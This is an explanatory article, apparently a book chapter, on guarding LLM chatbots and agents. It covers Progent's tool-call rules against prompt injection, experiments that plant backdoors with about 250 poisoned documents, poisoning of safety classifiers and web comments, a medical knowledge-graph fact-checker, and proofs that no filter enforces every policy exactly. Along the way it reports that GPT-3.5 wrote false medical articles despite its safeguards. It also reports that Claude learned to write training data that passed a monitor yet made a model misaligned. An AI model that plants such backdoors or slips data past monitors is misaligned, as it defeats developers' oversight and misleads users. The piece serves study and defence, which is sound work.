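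Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, with little effect on the user's tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. GPT-4o was used both to run the agent and to write the rules. Most of the remaining attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions looked relevant to the user's task.

Shi and colleagues set these tests to approve every new permission, as a careless user might. The solver's check therefore prevented nothing, and the improvement came from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. Even without revisions, its first set of rules reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed those first rules and every new permission, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, so a reviewer should find it easier to stay attentive than if every action needed approval.

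As with NeMo Guardrails, the software enforces rules exactly but still depends on a language model's judgement, here about what the rules should be. In the rerun for *SecureClaw*, at least 20 of the 629 attacks (about 3%) succeeded against Progent. Progent completed 59 of the 97 ordinary tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL's 29, so it may be the better choice for a company that can tolerate an occasional successful attack.

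*NOMOS* (2026), which turns a company's written policies into checks on tool calls, makes a similar comparison with simpler methods. Repeating the user's request to the model lowered task completion by almost nothing but let about a third of injections succeed. Removing tools that seemed irrelevant to the task lowered completion by 20.8 percentage points and still let 11.8% of injections succeed. The checks in *NOMOS* lowered completion by only 8.3 points, because they apply to each call separately and don't remove whole tools that the user may need.

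Rules of this kind can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task allows. Shi and colleagues give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into preferring the seller's product over other suitable ones. If a customer asks the bank's assistant to pick an insurance policy and pay for it, a dishonest comparison website could steer the choice. Rules about recipients or amounts wouldn't block the payment, because it would go to a legitimate insurer for a permitted amount.

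## The 250-document experiment: planting a hidden behaviour through training data

The attacks described so far take place while someone is using the model, but a poisoner acts months earlier, before the developer trains it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a language model, and that the number needed did not rise for models trained on far more clean text. A model's size therefore protects it less than researchers had assumed. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, used a harmless behaviour and fairly small models, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could make a commercial chatbot dangerous this way.

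### Backdoors and the percentage assumption

A company usually trains a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from public web pages. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller set of examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can poison the data used in either stage. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* also describes attacks on the reward model, a separate model that scores answers during some kinds of safety training. A few poisoned examples can make its scores wrong whenever a chosen phrase appears, and the chatbot then learns from those scores.

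A backdoor stays hidden until the input contains its trigger, unlike a planted false telephone number for the bank's fraud department, which could reach any customer who asked for it. If the trigger were three unusual words in a row, the attacker could type them at any time, but the bank could test its chatbot with a million customer questions and find nothing wrong, because no customer would type those words.

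Researchers used to describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, Yiming Zhang and colleagues let their attacker poison 0.1% of it. Measuring attacks this way makes large models look safe, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more documents to reach the same percentage. A common guideline, Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens for each parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts). The table compares 0.1% of the training data with 250 documents, assuming about 1,680 tokens per document, the average length of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents.

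| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

The 250 documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, total 420,000 tokens, or about 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. If attackers needed to control 0.1% of the training data, they would have to insert about 155,000 documents to target that model, and the number would rise as models grew.

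Souly and colleagues had reason to doubt this, because larger models learn more from each example, which could offset any dilution of the poison by extra clean text.

### Training 72 models

The researchers trained models of all four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random settings, producing 72 models.

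The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger. An attacker could use this to make a chatbot useless on certain pages, but the researchers chose gibberish mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A model without safety training will complete harmful text anyway, so researchers can't test a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers until after safety training.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens:

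$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with the trigger and without it. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.

With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 for every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. With 500, the results for the four sizes largely overlapped throughout training, but with 250 they varied more. In Anthropic's graphs for 250 documents, the smallest model changed last and ended with an increase of about 240, while the two largest ended with between 400 and 500. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description, and these differences don't suggest that larger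 models are harder to poison.

The graphs also help explain why 100 documents failed. The two largest models showed no effect until they had trained on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, after which the gibberish increased quickly. An attacker who gets slightly too few documents into the data may achieve nothing.

Besides varying the amount of clean text in these runs, the researchers tested the percentage of poison directly, using a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it further on mixtures with between 0.1% and 5% poison, this time to make it switch from English to German after the trigger. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally often, even though the percentages differed by up to 50 times. Packing many poisoned examples into one training step made each of them less effective, perhaps because the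 model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. The models almost never switched language without the trigger, and similar phrases rarely had any effect.

### Fewer than a hundred examples in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments used a more dangerous backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests as usual but to comply if the trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the percentage. They fitted a formula to the attack success rate, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples:

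$$\text{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

For a success rate of 80%, this formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The attacker therefore needs about four more examples when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas might fit as well, so this one is only a convenient summary of their runs.

The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public fine-tuning service. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The poisoned Llama model did no worse on general tests of reasoning than a copy fine-tuned without poison, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have had no warning.

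To poison fine-tuning data, an attacker needs access that most people lack, such as a job with a contractor that writes training examples. The researchers say that the feasibility of this has had less study than the feasibility of changing public web pages. But if the bank fine-tunes its chatbot on old customer chats, an employee who can edit them might need to change only a few dozen.

### How long a backdoor lasts

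Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 more training steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, and they couldn't explain why. In Llama, when all the poisoned data came at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

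Training against the planted behaviour worked much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples nearly removed it. The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, though. A company's safety training covers many harmful requests, so it might well weaken a backdoor that unlocks answers to them, but it is unlikely to include anything about a particular bank's telephone number, so a backdoor involving that number could survive.

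Earlier research is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. In a 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, gibberish backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning but most jailbreak backdoors did not. Hubinger and colleagues found the same year that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had planted theirs after pretraining. The 250-document study did not include realistic safety training of a full-size model, so it is still unclear how many poisoned web pages would leave a working backdoor in a finished chatbot.

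The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models in use. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code or bypassing safeguards. Earlier researchers found these behaviours harder to plant than gibberish.

### Would the text reach the training data?

UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can create web content that ends up in training data. But most web text never reaches training data, because developers discard much of what they collect. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text in a reader's comment would be kept. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on real sites.

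They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found that 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted. Filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset, then kept 5.5% of the pages. The chance of getting through all three stages is

$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

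or about 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the data, an attacker would have to try about $250/0.00134\approx 186{,}000$ pages. Graf and colleagues allow for a lower rate and put the number between 100,000 and a million, which they consider within reach of automated spam.

The true number could be much smaller or much larger. The calculation assumes that the attacker chooses pages without checking whether they have comments. If the attacker tried only pages with comments, the 3.4% would no longer apply and the number would fall to about 6,300. But Graf and colleagues recognised comment systems from the pages' code, so they also counted sites whose spam protection would stop the attacker. They also tested only one set of filters, and those at major AI companies may work differently.

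The inserted comments were also much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents, averaging 37.5 words (perhaps 50 tokens) compared with 1,680 tokens. At that length, 250 comments contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 in the original experiment. Neither team tested whether so little text could plant a backdoor.

The filters did little to single out the poison. They kept 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments, not much less than the 7.2% they kept with the original comments. They were designed to catch the wrong language, odd formatting and poor quality, not hostile text. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removes gibberish, so it would probably have stopped the documents in the 250-document experiment. But about two thirds of false claims survived, since a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

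Graf and colleagues then trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. This poison had no trigger. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to the attacker's preferred statement, before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. The table shows the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens.

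| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before instruction tuning, the poison affected models of all sizes about equally, but the larger models kept much less of the effect afterwards. This would help developers of large models if the trend continues well beyond 1.3 billion parameters. The trend may not apply to backdoors, which Hubinger and colleagues found more persistent in larger models. Ordinary instruction tuning is also more likely to change an opinion about cars, which the model can express at any time, than a response to a phrase that never appears in the tuning data.

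At the lowest rate of poison, 0.001%, the effect before instruction tuning grew with model size, from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. This fits the finding that the amount of poison matters more than the percentage, because 0.001% was about 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. The larger amount is about 10,000 comments of 50 tokens each. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many into the data. After instruction tuning, the effect in the largest model was only 2.3 points.

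An attacker might have more success against models for languages with little text online, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of the training data. Graf and colleagues also consider openly documented datasets more exposed, because attackers can study the filters in advance.

### What a guardrail layer can do about a poisoned model

A guardrail layer can catch some effects of poisoning even if nobody knows that the model is poisoned. If the bank's chatbot starts writing gibberish, a simple check on the output can block it. If a trigger makes the chatbot explain how to forge a payslip, a classifier trained to recognise such explanations can stop the answer, whatever caused it. Rules on actions work too. If a backdoor makes the model propose a transfer to a criminal's account, the customer still has to confirm the new payee.

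Checks on the input are much weaker because the bank doesn't know the trigger. Researchers have used phrases, sentence structure, writing style and punctuation as triggers. Souly and colleagues note that defences that look for anomalies in the input, such as very improbable words, can raise false alarms because real messages contain many anomalies too. A bank's customers type reference numbers, foreign names and spelling mistakes every day.

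Plausible falsehoods are the hardest to catch. A wrong telephone number looks like a right one, and neither contains anything that a classifier for harmful content is built to detect. The bank can check every telephone number in an answer against its directory, and a guardrail can check some other statements against known facts, but no company has a reference list for everything its chatbot might say.

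A bank that rents or downloads a model usually can't inspect the training data either. Some platforms now let developers sign their models, which helps a buyer confirm where a file came from. But a developer could sign a model without knowing it was poisoned. In their survey of threats to generative AI, Zhang and colleagues report that few developers sign their models and that there is no standard way to verify a model's integrity across platforms.

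A guardrail model can also be trained on poisoned data. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in classifiers that detect dangerous questions about biology. About 32 poisoned examples made a classifier let through almost every harmful request that contained the trigger, whether the training set had about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. They also poisoned a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Anthropic's internal data. With 32 poisoned examples, it missed 67 of 100 harmful requests containing the trigger, and with 128 it missed all 100.

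The attacker in this study is an insider who can edit the classifier's training data. Some of the poisoned classifiers also became worse at stopping other attacks, which might have alerted testers. Others worsened so little that Bowers and colleagues think testers would probably not notice. This is a guess, because they used fixed sets of attacks and no human testers. They advise companies to restrict access to the training data, which is sensible even if they are wrong about the testers.

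People outside the company might also be able to poison a guard model that its developer retrains on newly seen attacks. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data produced a missed-attack rate of up to 96% or a false-alarm rate of up to 100%.

If the bank builds its guard from the same pretrained model as its chatbot, a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect both. Using a guard from another developer reduces this risk, though both developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages.

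### Screening the training data

A guardrail checks only a finished model's inputs and outputs, so developers also try to remove poison before training. Reading a sample of the pretraining data is unlikely to find it. If every document for the 13-billion-parameter model were 1,680 tokens long, there would be about 155 million of them, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones. A fine-tuning set of 33,000 examples is small enough to check in full, at least with software. Bowers and colleagues suggest such a review but didn't test one.

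A screen can stop the attack even if it misses some of the poisoned documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, removing 150 of the 250 documents would have left 100, which was too few. An attacker who expected screening could plant more. If the screen removed 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker would need ten times as many, and the estimate of 186,000 pages would rise to 1.86 million.

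Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model. In the adaptive tests of prompt injection defences, the attacker had the advantage of responding to the defence. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it depends on the developer knowing what to look for. It is also weaker when the developer has published its filters, because an attacker can then test a text on them before posting it.

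Where a text came from may be more useful than its wording. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove readers' comments or filter them separately, trust pages less if anyone can post on them without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find recent additions. These measures would also discard a lot of useful discussion. Website owners can help by requiring accounts, limiting how often people post and moderating comments.

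Another approach is to limit the influence of examples that look extreme. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, worked out what this costs in a simplified model. Rare examples can contain real information. For instance, the only page about an unusual type of bank account may look as odd as a planted one. A strict limit therefore loses some of what the model should learn, while a loose limit lets the poison have more influence. When there is plenty of data, the damage to the model's general accuracy is proportional to

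$$\big(A\,\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\,\varepsilon\,\tau\big)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit, $\varepsilon$ is the share of poison, $A$ and $B$ are constants, and $q$ is lower when extreme examples are more common. As the limit gets looser, the lost information (the term with $A$) shrinks and the influence of the poison (the term with $B$) grows.

With the best choice of limit, the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ when data are plentiful. If data are scarce compared with what the model has to learn, it is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$, because there are too few clean examples to outweigh a poisoned one. For $q=2$, the exponents are 1 and ½, so removing three quarters of the poison would remove three quarters of the damage when data are plentiful, but only half when they are scarce.

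Halder and colleagues also trained real language models and found that the loss of quality followed a power law in the share of poisoned data, as in the theory. But they measured how well a model predicts clean text, and they used more poison than a backdoor needs. A model could score well on that measure and still have a backdoor from 250 documents, so the theory is more useful for judging the cost of a screen than for judging whether the screen has made a model safe.

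Screens that judge the content of each example can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) let Claude practise against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude eventually wrote training data that passed the monitor but made a small research model misaligned (behaving in ways its developers would not want). In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that 5,000 poisoned examples had no visible effect on their own. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, the trained model showed the planted behaviour in 72% of its responses to prompts with the trigger.

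A developer who tests each batch of data separately could therefore approve a batch that does harm only in the final mixture. Testing the model trained on the whole mixture avoids that mistake, but it will still miss a backdoor unless a test question contains the trigger.

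## A medical fact-checker for the answers of a poisoned model

Medicine comes closer than banking to having a complete reference list of facts. Researchers have compiled large databases of accepted relations between drugs, diseases and symptoms, and software can compare a chatbot's answers with them. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using models they had poisoned with false medical articles. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but the published figures imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

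### Poisoning The Pile

The researchers simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text often used for pretraining. Most of its medical terms appear in research papers and abstracts, but many are on ordinary web pages, where anyone can publish. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, the researchers chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They poisoned some topics and kept the others as controls.

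OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the false articles, and its safeguards didn't prevent this. Generating 50,000 articles of about 600 tokens each cost less than $100. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* suggests that many safeguards rely too much on alarming words, and an article can play down a drug's risks without using them.

The researchers trained six poisoned models with 1.3 billion parameters and a clean model for comparison. False articles replaced 0.5% or 1% of the poisoned models' training tokens. In further runs, the researchers lowered the share to as little as 0.001% and trained larger models with 4 billion parameters. The larger models trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% was about a million tokens, or some 1,700 articles. None of the poisoning relied on a trigger in the prompt.

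The researchers had each model continue short openings, such as a drug's name followed by "risks", and clinicians judged whether the results were harmful. The models with 0.5% or 1% poison wrote more harmful text about the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, about other medical subjects too. At 0.001%, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot reports that over 7% of all answers were harmful at the same level. Carew, who summarised the study for other doctors, reports a P value of 0.038, which means that a rise this large would appear by chance about once in 26 trials if the poison had no effect. That is fairly weak evidence for the study's most striking number, and Carew adds that the researchers tested only one training collection.

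The researchers estimated that poisoning 0.001% of the two trillion tokens used to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles. This assumes that an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data poisoned. If it depends more on the number of poisoned documents, as it did for backdoors in the 250-document experiment, an attacker might need far fewer articles.

The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one on five medical benchmarks, including MedQA, which uses questions from doctors' licensing exams. This may be because a broad exam contains few questions on the poisoned topic. Models this small also probably get many questions wrong anyway, which leaves their scores little room to fall, but *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o, a much more capable model, after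 fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

Alber and colleagues also tried three ordinary remedies: telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine, giving it relevant research abstracts to read, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harm. The researchers caution that their models had no training in following instructions or using supplied documents, so a finished chatbot might respond better.

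### Looking up each statement

The layer they built compares answers with a knowledge graph, a database of concepts joined by named relations. Each entry is a triplet, such as aspirin – may treat – headache. They used BIOS, a graph that software compiled from medical papers, and cut it down to 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets. The layer handles an answer as follows:

1. GPT-4 picks out the medical statements and rewrites each as a triplet.
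2. A small model trained on medical searches turns the parts of the triplet into lists of numbers, and the software finds the nearest concepts and relation in the graph. "Lung cancer" can therefore match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the software ignores looser ones.
3. The software accepts the statement if the graph contains the resulting triplet and flags it if not.
4. If the statement was negative, the software reverses the verdict.

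One flagged statement is enough to flag the whole passage.

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Aspirin can relieve a headache. It also treats haemorrhagic stroke." A haemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in the brain, which aspirin can make worse because it hinders clotting. GPT-4 produces two triplets, aspirin – may treat – headache and aspirin – may treat – haemorrhagic stroke. The software accepts the first, which should be in the graph, and flags the second, which isn't. If the chatbot had correctly written that aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke, the software would still flag the missing triplet, but the last step would change the flag to an acceptance.

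This fact-checker takes its verdict from a fixed list, and a doctor can see which relation was missing, whereas the fact-checking rail in NeMo Guardrails relies on a language model. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, describes the layer as interpretable, independent of the model it checks and easy to run on consumer hardware. Only the lookup can run on such hardware, because GPT-4 runs on OpenAI's servers.

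### Recall, precision and F1

Here recall is the share of harmful passages that the layer flags, and precision the share of flagged passages that are harmful. F1 stays low if either is low:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 0.803\times 0.919}{0.803+0.919}\approx 0.857$$

Alber and colleagues report that the fact-checker had a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 80.3% and an F1 of 85.7%. Artsi and colleagues give the precision as 81.3%, which would make F1 86.3%. They probably took the wrong figure from Alber and colleagues' paper, since 81.3% is the fact-checker's recall for single statements.

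A precision of 80.3% seems to mean that only one alarm in five is false, but that depends on how many of the tested passages were harmful. The layer judged 78.1% of passages correctly, so it was wrong about 21.9%. If $h$ is the harmful share, the errors consist of missed passages and false alarms:

$$0.219=0.081h+0.919h\times\frac{0.197}{0.803}$$

This gives $h\approx 0.71$, so about 71% of the test passages were harmful. The layer flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 passages, first with the test's own share of harmful passages and then with two assumed shares.

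| Of 1,000 passages | 71% harmful | 10% harmful | 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 657 | 92 | 9 |
| Harmful, missed | 58 | 8 | 1 |
| Harmless, flagged | 161 | 508 | 559 |
| Precision | 80% | 15% | 2% |

For single statements, recall was 81.3% and precision 79.7%. If 100 of 1,000 statements were harmful, the layer would miss about 19 of them and flag about 436 harmless ones.

A chatbot that withheld every flagged answer would therefore be almost useless, even if one answer in ten were harmful. The F1 score does not reflect this because 71% of the test passages are harmful. A rule that flagged every passage would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 of about 83%, only slightly below the layer's 85.7%.

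The same problem appeared when the researchers tested a second graph, UMLS, a large American database of medical vocabulary. It contained only about 11% of the true relations they looked for. With it, the software flagged nearly everything, including about 92% of harmless passages, which raised recall to 94.5%. F1 was still 81.8%.

The lookup itself works well. When the researchers skipped GPT-4 and tested triplets taken directly from the BIOS graph, mixed with shuffled versions that it didn't contain, F1 was 99.3%. A high score was almost inevitable because the graph also supplied the correct answers, but the result suggests that most errors come from statement extraction, concept matching, and gaps in the graph.

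### Where a graph of facts stops

The layer treats anything missing from the graph as false. If a trial shows that an old drug works against another disease, the layer will flag correct answers about it until someone updates the graph. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* warns that medical graphs are costly to maintain and may lag behind clinical knowledge. BIOS avoids some of the cost because software compiles it from papers, but any errors or outdated claims in those papers may enter the graph.

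Gaps in the graph can cause false alarms about treatments, but when a statement is negative, they can conceal a false claim about safety. Suppose a chatbot says that a drug does not interact with a blood thinner, and the graph lacks a real interaction between them. The software finds no such triplet, reverses the verdict because the statement is negative, and accepts a false and dangerous claim.

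A triplet also leaves out much of what makes advice safe. "Aspirin may treat headache" doesn't specify a dose, so it is true whether the chatbot recommends one tablet or thirty. The graph also can't be used to determine how urgently a patient with chest pain needs care.

Omissions are an even bigger gap, because they leave a fact-checker no statement to look up. *First, do NOHARM* studied AI recommendations for real cases in which doctors had consulted specialists, and included harm from what the AI left out. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical tools. Up to 24.6% of cases carried a risk of severe harm, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

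Outside medicine, the method suits a field with settled facts and someone to maintain the list. A bank could use it to check answers about fees and account rules, but not about whether a customer should fix their mortgage rate.

### Later work on graphs and poisoned facts

Several groups have extended the experiment's fact-checking step. The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* found 12 studies that used knowledge graphs to reduce errors, some by checking finished answers. No one seems to have repeated the full experiment by poisoning a medical model and then screening its answers with a graph.

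*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a checker called FAITH. It finds the shortest path between two concepts in UMLS, which may run through other concepts, and scores how well the relations along that path fit the statement. This makes UMLS more useful than it was for Alber and colleagues, whose method needed a direct link. If FAITH can't find a concept, it marks the statement as unverifiable and leaves it out of the score. This avoids false alarms about new drugs but also lets false statements about them through.

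FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.70 with the ratings of 20 British clinicians, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, though the test used only 16 questions. FAITH was less good at finding the statement that a clinician considered most wrong, with 65% precision and 59% recall. When GPT-4o declined to answer the questions on which FAITH scored it lowest, its accuracy on the remaining MedQA questions improved.

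A graph can make checking worse if it covers too little. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared a graph that covered 62.7% of the concept pairs in its test answers with one that covered 94.2%. For one medical model, a checker that used only retrieved text marked 14.6% of statements as contradicted. Adding the smaller graph raised this to 27.3%, largely through false contradictions. Adding the larger graph raised it only to 15.7%, though the two graphs also contained different kinds of relations.

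Ji and colleagues therefore let the graph overrule the text only when the text strongly supports a statement and the graph strongly conflicts with it. In their example, retrieved passages seem to support the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections, because none mentions Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness linked to aspirin. The claim scores 0.93 on the text check and 0.05 on the graph check. The combined score is 0.18, so the checker rejects it. On statements where adding the graph changed the verdict, the checker's agreement with human judges rose from 63.4% to 69.8%.

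*KG-Guard* (2026) applies a related method outside medicine, to questions that a model answers from a general knowledge graph. On one standard question set, it detected errors with a precision of 84.9% and a recall of 81.3%. GPT-5-mini, used as a judge with the same graph, had similar precision but caught only 45.3% of errors. This setting is easier than open medical advice because the answers should be in the graph.

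Checking whether a model states a poisoned fact does not show how much that fact affects its answers in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. In a game, a simple program then chose a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time, but in the game they led the program to it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on the truth.

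When poisoned with half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which poisoning switched the model from the correct choice to the false one. If medical models behave similarly, a poisoned chatbot could state every fact about two drugs correctly and still recommend the wrong one, and checking its statements against the graph would not reveal the error.

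## Proofs that no filter can enforce every policy exactly

The medical fact-checker missed some harmful passages and flagged many harmless ones. A more complete graph and better extraction of statements would reduce both kinds of error. But for some policies no filter can eliminate both, as Ahmed Amer, Loren Kinczel and Darrell Long proved in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (November 2026). Their main theorem also separates the policies a filter can enforce perfectly from those it can't.

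### Decidable and undecidable policies

Suppose the bank gives its chatbot two rules. It must never output the account number 40718835, and it must never output a program that deletes files when someone runs it.

A policy is decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids any given text. The account-number rule is decidable because a short program can compare the number with every run of eight characters in the text. A ban on any finite list of phrases is also decidable. The output filter that leaked nothing in 500 rounds of attacks enforced a rule of this kind, which covers only the exact string.

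The file-deletion rule is much harder to check. A checker could look for the usual commands, but there are many ways to delete a file, and a program that contains such a command may never execute it. Running the program on an isolated computer would show that it breaks the rule if it deleted something. But a program that deletes nothing in the first hour might still do so in the second, so testing can't in general confirm that a program is safe.

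No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will delete a file. Suppose one could. For any program P, we could write a new program that simulates P without touching any files and then deletes one. The new program would delete a file if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that used the algorithm to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite, running forever if predicted to finish and stopping if predicted to run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

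The same reasoning applies to much more than deleted files. By Rice's theorem (1953), any policy that judges programs purely by their behaviour is undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none. In 1987, Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can recognise every computer virus. A rule against false statements of arithmetic is also undecidable, but it becomes decidable if it covers only statements about addition.

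Small changes to a rule can make it decidable. For example, the bank could forbid programs that delete a file within their first million steps. A checker could then run each program for a million steps and stop.

### The exact-filter theorem

Amer and colleagues call a filter sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Either property is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or passing everything. They prove that if a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

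Half of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm can decide the policy, the filter can run that algorithm on each output and block whatever it finds to be forbidden. The other half shows that anyone with an exact filter could use it to decide the policy:

1. Suppose an exact filter exists. It takes a prompt and an output, and always returns either "block" or "pass".
2. Choose any text. Go through every combination of a prompt and the model's random choices, in a fixed order, until the model produces that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce anything.
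3. Give the filter the text and the prompt that produced it. Because the filter is exact, it blocks the text if the policy forbids it and passes the text otherwise.
4. This procedure gives the right answer for every text, so it is an algorithm that decides the policy.

An undecidable policy has no such algorithm, so it can't have an exact filter. The search in step 2 might take longer than the age of the universe, but the proof only requires that it end.

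The assumption about the model is stronger than necessary. For the file-deletion rule, the model only needs to be able to write the programs used in the argument about P. Using a language model as the filter doesn't help, because a language model is also an algorithm. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because for an undecidable policy, any randomized filter will be wrong at least half the time on some output.

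### What a sound filter has to block

Every filter for an undecidable policy makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter made only finitely many, a version of it with those verdicts reversed would be exact, even if nobody knew which verdicts to reverse. But the theorem rules out an exact filter for such a policy.

A sound filter lets nothing forbidden through, so it can err only by blocking permitted outputs, and it must therefore block infinitely many of them. By the same argument, a filter that never blocks a permitted output must let through infinitely many forbidden ones.

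The theorem shows that a filter makes infinitely many mistakes, but not how much those mistakes matter. A filter could in principle be right about every text shorter than a thousand pages and make all its mistakes on longer ones.

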